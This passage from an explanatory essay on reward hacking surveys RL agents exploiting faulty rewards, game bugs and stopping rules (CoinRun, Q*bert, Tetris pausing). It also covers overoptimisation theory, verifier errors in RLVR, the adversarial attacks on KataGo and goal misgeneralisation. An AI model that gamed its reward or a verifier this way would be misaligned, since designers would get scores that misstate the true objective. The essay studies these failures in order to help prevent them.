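The Sonic benchmark uses much the same idea. Its distance reward is positive for running right and negative for running left, so an agent that runs back and forth ends up with no more points than it began with. But the agent also loses points when it has to go left to make progress. In one level, the player must go left for a while to get past an obstacle, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds before the total passes its earlier peak. When Nichol and colleagues trained their own agents, they rewarded only getting further right than before in the same attempt. This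 removed the penalty for going back, and agents still couldn't gain points by covering the same ground twice.

Potential-based shaping would not have helped the boat. Suppose a designer adds a potential that rises along the course in the invented race. The course is now worth 12.3 − Φ(s₀) and the loop 28.4 − Φ(s₀), so the loop still leads by 16.1. Ng and colleagues proved that such shaping preserves whichever policy was optimal under the original reward, even one the designer does not want. A finishing bonus of more than 44 does work, because it is not potential-based and changes which policy is optimal. Potential-based shaping is for designers who trust their original reward and want the agent to learn from it faster.

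### A wrong reward, a bug or a bad stopping rule

Researchers and journalists have collected many such exploits. Sorting them by what went wrong is more useful than lumping them together, but it requires reading the original accounts where possible.

A simulated robot arm learned to flip a Lego brick because its reward was faulty. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful design than retellings do, which give the impression that the arm was simply rewarded for height. The arm was meant to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for stacking did not learn the task, because random movements almost never stack anything. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for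 stacking. In the published version, a brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. While they were still designing the rewards, they calculated the one for grasping from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent learned to collect that reward by turning the brick over.

Popov and colleagues also found that one agent grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another would not stack it at all, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, so the flip was a mistake that the team found and corrected during development. That makes it less alarming than the usual anecdote and probably more typical of how designers meet these problems. The team also avoided the intermediate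 rewards by starting attempts partway through successful runs by an already trained agent, which let the arm learn from the stacking reward alone.

An agent can also score highly by exploiting a bug, as one did in the arcade game Q*bert. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents with an evolution strategy, which uses only the final score of each game. Each round, it plays a game with each of 798 random variations of a neural network, then moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. One agent completed the first level of Q*bert and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of advancing to the next level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The researchers did not know why. The gaming site Kotaku reports that human players have reproduced the glitch, which involves stepping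 on certain blocks just before the level changes.

The agent could not do this reliably. The researchers tested the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, and it scored poorly in 22 of those tests. Their best Q*bert result is an average of about 263,000 points, which is roughly what eight games near a million and 22 poor ones would produce. A reader who sees only the average would think the agent consistently played very well.

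An agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog exploited a bug too. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) asked people to build agents that could play levels they had not trained on, and Kotaku reports that one agent slipped through the walls of the game's water zones. Kotaku also says the agent was rewarded with the game's score, which rises with rings and defeated enemies. Nichol and colleagues, who built the benchmark, instead specify a reward for horizontal progress. This explains the behaviour better, since an agent that passes through a wall on its way right earns points immediately. Rewarding progress was reasonable, and the fault was in the game's walls, which should have been solid. The bug does not seem to have decided the contest. OpenAI reported that the winners used general learning methods and no tricks specific to the competition, and the best of them scored 4,692 out of a theoretical 10,000.

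Agents can similarly exploit flaws in simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Ready or Not*, a newsletter article, describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world, where the hiders built shelters out of movable objects. After about 450 million games, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and push it along, which let them ride up to the hiders' walls and get in. The hiders eventually responded by locking every object they did not need for their own shelter. This closed the loophole without the researchers' help, but the physics remained wrong. The article suggests that similar methods might train rescue robots, but a real robot cannot push along the box it is standing on.

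An agent can exploit the rules for ending a game even when the points and the software are fine. Kotaku describes a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that played Tetris by trying to raise its score. Each piece it dropped earned a few points, so it dropped pieces as fast as possible without arranging them into lines. When the next piece was about to end the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Pausing earns nothing, so it is better than losing only if losing lowers the score. The designers could remove the pause button or end every game after a fixed time, paused or not. The Sonic benchmark ends each attempt after 4,500 timesteps, and the main agents in the paper could not press the start button.

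A different stopping rule made another Q*bert exploit possible. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue after the agent lost a life so that agents could learn strategies that extend over several lives. One agent learned to wait until an enemy was beside it and then jump off the platform. The enemy followed it over the edge, and killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life. The agent did this repeatedly instead of completing the level. Ending the game at the first death would have made the loop worthless, but it would also have ruled out any legitimate strategy that sacrifices a life. Changing the points for the enemy would also have prevented the exploit, so this case doesn't fit neatly under one heading.

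### Is this just ingenuity?

Some people see these exploits as successes because the agent found an excellent way to achieve the objective it was given, often one that its designers had missed. On this view, the lagoon strategy shows that the learning algorithm worked well, and calling it a failure blames the agent for its designers' mistake.

This is right as a judgement on the algorithm. The training and search that produced AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol favoured moves that led to more wins, whether or not they looked sensible to people. The boat found the lagoon in a similar way, because nothing in its training required it to play as people usually do.

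*Back to Basics* offers an even closer comparison, because one algorithm produced both kinds of result. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, its best agent made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, scoring many points in a short time. In Q*bert, the same algorithm found the blinking platforms. Nobody objects to the Breakout strategy, because the aim of the game is to clear bricks efficiently.

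These cases differ in whether the designers accept the result once they have seen it. Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, as its designers wanted, but the boat's strategy in the lagoon did not give OpenAI an agent that could race.

Whether an unexpected solution counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the rest. The box-surfing seekers could be useful to someone who studies how competition leads to new strategies and useless to someone who builds rescue robots. The judgement is still not just a matter of opinion, because designers can state their purpose before training starts. Even without knowing about the lagoon, OpenAI could have written down that a racing agent must finish the race. It would then have had a second result to check, and would not have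 mistaken the agent's 20% advantage over human players for good racing.

The ingenuity reply also overlooks that better algorithms can make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one can end up closer to what the designers intended. A less capable agent in CoastRunners might never have learned to circle in time to hit three targets as they reappeared, and might have followed the course because it had found nothing that scored higher.

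## When does pushing a proxy further start to hurt the true objective?

Training on an imperfect score often helps at first, because much of what raises an untrained agent's score also brings the agent closer to the goal. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for training that continues past the point where the true objective begins to fall. That point depends on what is wrong with the proxy, and the simplest kind of error produces no such point.

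### Noise by itself shrinks the gains

Suppose a proxy equals the true value plus random noise that has nothing to do with the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value to expect from a given proxy score:

expected true value = average true value + (proxy score − average proxy score) × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true value, meaning how widely it varies, and N is the variance of the noise. If both averages are zero and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example of exam marks that mix knowledge and luck. A proxy score of 2 then predicts a true value of 1, and a score of 4 predicts 2. If this were the only error, designers could push the proxy as far as they liked and lose only effort.

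The formula assumes that the true value follows a bell curve and that the noise either does too or stays within a narrow range. It doesn't hold when errors are rare but large. For example, a gauge might be exact 999 times in 1,000 and read 10 too high the rest of the time, while the true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 3 is almost certainly correct, but a reading of 10 is almost certainly a fault, because a true value of 10 hardly ever occurs. The expected true value behind a reading of 10 is therefore about 0, and someone who searches for the highest reading will find faults rather than high true values.

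Gao and colleagues saw the true objective fall in their own experiments, so well-behaved noise could not be the whole explanation.

### How training can overshoot

Karwowski and colleagues explain reversals by treating every policy as a point in space. For each state s and action a, they count how often the policy takes that action in that state, and they discount later turns as usual. The list of these counts is the policy's occupancy measure:

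η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at turn t)

In the coin game, a coin worth 0.1 reappears every turn on the square beside the start. If γ is 0.9 and an agent steps onto the coin's square and waits there forever, its count is 1 for "move right from the start", 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for "wait on the coin's square", and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward: 1 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.

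Because the return is a weighted sum of the counts, it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. The possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. The true reward and the proxy each have a direction in which their return rises fastest. The angle between these two directions, measured within the space that the polytope occupies, shows how far the rewards disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

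Pushing a proxy further can start to lower the true reward even in an invented two-dimensional example. Suppose the possible policies are the points (x, y) where x is at least 0, y is between 0 and 4, and x + y/2 is at most 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so the proxy gives equal weight to x, which the designers want, and y, which they don't care about. The directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45 degrees apart.

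Training by steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. It starts at (0, 0) and goes diagonally until it hits the sloping boundary at (2, 2). There it can no longer raise x and y together, but it can still raise the proxy by sliding along the boundary, where it loses 1 unit of x for every 2 units of y it gains, until y reaches its limit at (1, 4).

| Point | Proxy (x + y) | True reward (x) | Proxy gained per unit of distance on the next leg |
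|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0.45 |
| (1, 4) | 5 | 1 | none available |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true reward rises to 2 and then falls to 1. The best policy for the true reward is (3, 0), which scores only 3 on the proxy. The proxy matches the designers' wishes exactly as well at (2, 2) as it did at the start. The true reward falls because the agent has run out of ways to increase both x and y and now has to trade one for the other.

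This geometry also makes longer training riskier. As steepest ascent meets new faces of the polytope, it turns further from the proxy's uphill direction, so each unit of distance adds less proxy reward and is more likely to reduce true reward. True reward is less likely to start falling when the angle between the two rewards is smaller. Karwowski and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that most training algorithms follow roughly this kind of path, since these algorithms also climb step by step.

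Karwowski and colleagues saw this rise and fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which all used small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated environments of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two rewards at random, called one the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies on each proxy under increasing pressure, where less pressure means that the policy acts more randomly. The version published in 2024 reports 30,400 data points in total. They counted any drop, however small, so the percentage doesn't show how large the drops were.

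### When to stop

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. Let φ be the angle between the direction in which training is moving and the proxy's uphill direction. Each unit of distance then raises the proxy by ‖R‖ cos φ, where ‖R‖ is the proxy's steepness (√2, or 1.41, in the example). Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that its uphill direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case it leans directly away from the direction of travel, at an angle of φ + θ. Once this passes 90 degrees, the next step could lower the true reward. That happens when cos φ is less than sin θ, so training should stop as soon as

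proxy gained per unit of distance < ‖R‖ × sin θ

With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold in the example is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. Moving along the diagonal raises the proxy reward by 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. Moving along the boundary would raise it by only 0.45, so training stops at (2, 2), where the true reward peaks.

To apply the rule, designers need the occupancy measures of successive policies to calculate the distance between them. In a large environment, they can only estimate these measures from sample runs, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. They also need an upper limit on θ, and a limit that is too low removes the protection. If the designers in the example believed that the angle was at most 18 degrees, the threshold would be 0.44 and training would continue all the way to (1, 4). Karwowski and colleagues suggest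 estimating θ with an expensive but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement, but this is practical only where such a measure exists.

Following the rule can also mean missing out on reward. Suppose the designers actually wanted y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy. Moving from (2, 2) to (1, 4) would double the true reward from 2 to 4, but the rule stops at (2, 2) because it is designed to prevent a drop in any true reward within the limit. In the experiments, it prevented every drop but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential.

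### Could designers pick a proxy that never hurts?

If raising a proxy could never lower the true reward, nobody would need a stopping rule. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such proxies exist. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

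Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. They show that a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because among the eight possible combinations of clean rooms, it never ranks a worse one above a better one.

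The proxy is safe only if the robot is limited to those eight options. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time and do nothing otherwise, or it could always clean the kitchen. The attic-and-bedroom proxy scores the first plan higher (0.5 against 0), although that plan's true reward is lower (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there is more than one action, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the current step. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. In the first case the proxy is as good as the true reward, and in the second it gives the agent nothing to learn from. The same result holds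 if the agent may use only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness.

The plane example shows why. If the uphill directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by any angle, some small step will raise the proxy and lower the true reward. From (1, 1), a step to (0.9, 1.2) raises the proxy from 2 to 2.1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.9. When the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there are gaps between the points, so a proxy can differ from the true reward without reversing how it ranks any two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful proxy of this kind exists for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike.

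The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never go from the better one to the worse one. Their definition also counts harmless pairs. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes would score badly on its proxy if it solved climate change instead, but designers have no reason to fear that. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

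*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. The choice of base can therefore change whether a result counts as hacking. In the plane example, the final policy earns a true reward of 1, which is better than the start at (0, 0) and worse than the policy at (2, 2). An engineer might compare the final policy with the start when deciding whether to deploy the system, but needs to compare it with the peak at (2, 2) when deciding when to end training.

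### Measuring the peak in language models

A language model can produce so many answers that nobody can compute the shape of its polytope. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall directly. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on nine tenths of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold score.

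They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To measure how far either method moves from the original model, they used the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of answers, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling it follows from n alone:

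KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from a starting value of zero:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α governs the early gains and β how quickly they diminish. With round numbers of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = 2.5. The gold score peaks there at 1.25, with a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers would raise the divergence to about 10 nats and lower the gold score to 1.16. With these values, overshooting the peak wastes a lot of computation but lowers the gold score fairly little.

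Both formulas were fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The best evidence for the other formula is that it held up in a new experiment that went to n = 60,000, after Gao and colleagues had chosen it using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats.

With better proxies, the gold score fell later and less steeply. β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a given size. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times did not help.

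The size of the language model being optimised mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

They attribute the shortfall in the early gains mainly to noise, and the later decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. These explanations fit the curves, but the experiments do not isolate either cause. The gold score also comes from a model, so the results do not measure how that model's scores differ from what people want.

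KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit of 10 nats, for example, would restrict reinforcement learning more. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score.

### Does the curve appear without a separate reward model?

Direct alignment algorithms, which became popular after 2022, don't use a separate reward model. They train the language model on pairs of answers, making the one people preferred more likely relative to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rise and fall still occurs without a separate reward model.

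It didn't. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven settings for how closely the model had to stay to its starting point. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Under all three algorithms, as the models moved further from their starting points, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. With loose settings, the models did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

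The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling has that form. The new results therefore support the general shape of the curve but do little to settle which formula describes it.

Model size also mattered in direct alignment, where the smallest model deteriorated most and almost immediately. This can be reconciled with the weak effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found, because in direct alignment the language model is also the reward model. An answer's reward is how much more likely the model makes it than the original model did. Making the model larger therefore improves the proxy as well as the policy, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models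 lead to less overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model also relied much more heavily on length, a sign of a weaker proxy, since length is a simple feature that is easy to learn and easy to overdo.

### When a verifier accepts some wrong answers

Most of this evidence concerns proxies that give a graded score. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can still accept a wrong answer, such as a program that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) works out when training on such a verifier makes a model less accurate.

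Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model's accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises acceptance from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%. Accuracy then falls from 35% to 32%, even though the reward has gone up by more than half. In general, accuracy falls whenever

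p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows, and the right side is the accuracy gained from accepting more answers.

Two effects influence how q grows. Training reinforces accepted answers partly in proportion to how often the model already produces them, so a common accepted error gets more reinforcement than a rare correct answer. Moya and colleagues call this hack bias. They call the second effect leakage. Because all answers depend on the same network, an adjustment that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, or it may work against them.

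In the simplest case, a model chooses among three answers: one correct and accepted, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. A separate adjustable number controls the probability of each. Here q, the correct answer's share of accepted answers, grows only if q > ½, so whichever accepted answer is more common at the start gains share over the other. In a real network the threshold can differ because answers share parameters.

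Moya and colleagues simulated three starting points in a simple choice problem. When 10% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong at the start, accuracy and reward both improved. At 30%, accuracy improved and then declined. At 50%, it declined throughout the simulation. The verifier was equally faulty in all three, so to predict the outcome, designers need to know both how the verifier can go wrong and how often the model already makes the mistakes the verifier misses.

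They then tried a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and first trained the model on data that included copied hints, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but not how often it does in practice.

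The theory assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct answer and that training proceeds in perfectly smooth steps. One result depends very little on the details of training: no analysis of the training record can reveal whether accuracy is falling. The verifier would return the same rewards, and training would leave the same record, if all the accepted answers were correct. Designers therefore need outside information, such as audits of some accepted answers.

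### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted bend gradually, so a designer who periodically checks the true objective has a fair chance of noticing the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases without a gradual decline to warn the designer. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policy networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the network grew, and for four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

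In one traffic task, a program controls some of the cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short average journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the motorway slightly, while larger networks stop their cars from merging by holding them on the slip road.

An example with invented numbers shows how keeping cars from merging can raise the average speed but lengthen the average journey. Suppose 40 cars are on the motorway and 10 are waiting to join. If the 10 merge, everyone drives at 20 metres a second. If they stay put, the other 40 can drive at 28, and the average speed rises to 22.4 because only a minority of the cars are stationary. Over 2 kilometres, though, the average journey goes from 100 seconds to about 191, even if the blocked drivers wait only ten minutes and then also drive at 28 metres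 a second.

Partial blocking would slow the motorway and also delay the network's own cars, so the policy is likely to switch directly between merging and blocking. Similarly, in the polytope, a small change in the proxy's tilt can move the best policy from one corner to a distant one.

Training time and fineness of control also mattered. In Riverraid, where one proxy under-penalised jerky movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training at first improved both rewards and then lowered the true one. In another traffic experiment, giving the program finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.

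Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies had been bad from the start. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated both early in training and at the end, yet the true reward could still fall. The exception was the traffic task in which larger networks block the slip road, where the correlation was negative. That task clearly illustrates a sudden switch, but it is a poor example of a proxy that looked trustworthy beforehand.

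Capability matters much more in Pan and colleagues' results than in Gao and colleagues', partly because Pan and colleagues tested a wider range. Gao and colleagues compared two language models that differed in size by a factor of five, and they say that other sizes might show trends they missed. Pan and colleagues covered differences at least 20 times as large.

The two studies also started from different levels of capability. Pan and colleagues trained networks on tasks where a smaller one might never find the high-scoring strategy, whereas both language models in the other study could already write fluently before optimisation. If a proxy overrates long answers, a model of either size can write them, so a larger model gains no new way to exploit the fault. This suggests that extra capability hurts when it first brings a damaging strategy within reach, and makes little difference if the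 model could already use that strategy. This is an inference, since neither study varied the size of a language model from one that could not exploit its proxy to one that could.

Gao and colleagues also compared models' true reward at the same distance from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues compared whatever policies training had produced. Two models could follow the same curve of true reward against distance and still end at different points on it if one moved further. Comparing at equal distance doesn't seem to have hidden an effect of model size in the 2022 language models, because the larger one moved less far in the same number of training steps.

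Greater capability can also help the true objective. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks usually flew better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points in the game, and both rewards rose together. However, a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, and they collected the proxy reward for staying alive.

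## Can an agent trained on the right score still learn the wrong thing?

Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, Go programs train on the right score, because their designers want them to win and reward them for winning. Researchers tested whether this training had made KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, very hard to beat. KataGo far surpassed human players, but it regularly lost to programs that amateurs can beat.

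### How KataGo learns from its own games

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses both outputs to guide a search through possible continuations, and it tends to play the move it explored most. The steps in this search are called visits, and their number measures how far KataGo looks into a position.

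Training then adjusts the policy output towards the moves the search favoured, and the value output towards the result of the game. The search usually plays better than the network would alone, which gives the network stronger play to imitate.

The results are always correct, but they cover only positions that come up when KataGo plays itself. Suppose a certain formation appears in one self-play game in 100,000, and KataGo always misjudges it. Correcting the mistake would change at most one result in 100,000, so the mistake has almost no effect on training. KataGo may not even lose that one game, because its opponent misjudges the formation too. But an opponent who can steer every game into the formation can win every time.

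Researchers had reason to expect self-play to remove such weaknesses, because an idealised version converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit, and ordinary self-play tends to find and correct easy exploits.

### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for blind spots in KataGo by training other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Each adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

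The first, the pass-adversary, was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes too early, the adversary also passes, and the game ends.

The adversary wins because of how the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, score the board. Two human players would usually agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, giving KataGo the area and the game. Under the version of Tromp-Taylor used here, a computer removes only stones enclosed by groups that are provably safe from capture, so the stray stones stay and KataGo gets no points for the area around them.

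KataGo lost these games under rules that it had trained to win under. Some people dismissed the losses as a technicality and suggested that KataGo was passing as a human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it had met these rules in training at least as often as any other set. The weakness was narrow, though, because the pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games when the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

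They then trained a second adversary against this patched version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This cyclic adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring. KataGo would lose under any scoring convention, because the adversary captures the stones.

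The cyclic adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Without the patch, KataGo lost 97.3% of games. More search helped, but the unpatched KataGo still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

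Yet amateurs beat both adversaries. KataGo beats amateurs, the adversaries beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversaries, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is called non-transitivity, and a single scale of playing strength cannot describe it. The Elo system, for example, gives each player a rating R and predicts

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The cyclic adversary would need a rating about 620 points above KataGo's to win 97.3% of their games. KataGo's rating is far above any amateur's, so the formula predicts that the adversary would easily beat amateurs, but it loses to them. These losses also show that Wang and colleagues had found a weakness in KataGo rather than trained a better Go player.

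People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every game. Other players have used the same strategy to beat several other strong Go programs.

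### Why the defences didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three stronger defences. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions. They also trained one network over nine rounds, in each of which an adversary learned to beat the network and the network then learned to beat the adversary. The third defence was a Go program built around a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge a group's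 safety locally, in a way that fails for large groups.

The table shows how often newly trained adversaries beat each program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
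| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a further round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Network after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Network after nine rounds | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

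The network in the nine-round experiment quickly learned to defend against known attacks, beating each round's adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. New variations on the ring still beat it, although people find the variations about equally easy to handle. The training did make attacks harder against deeper search, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows.

The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are not the only cause. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, estimates that this program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, which makes it somewhat weaker than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same approach may never explore certain positions. They did not train a comparable program without self-play to test this. They suggest training against a varied population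 of opponents and finding new attacks with less computing power. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

### The coin at the end of the level

KataGo plays to win but misjudges some positions. An agent can also learn to do something other than what it was rewarded for, even if the reward is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. Software can generate practically unlimited levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

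Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same behaviour and earned the same return, so the reward could not favour either aim. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a different aim from the rewarded one because the two coincided during training.

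An agent that only runs right will often hit the moved coin by accident, so how often it collects the coin is a misleading measure of whether it is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple script cycling through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained their own agent and found that it earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than their own invisible-coin comparison predicted, so the coin may have slightly influenced it.

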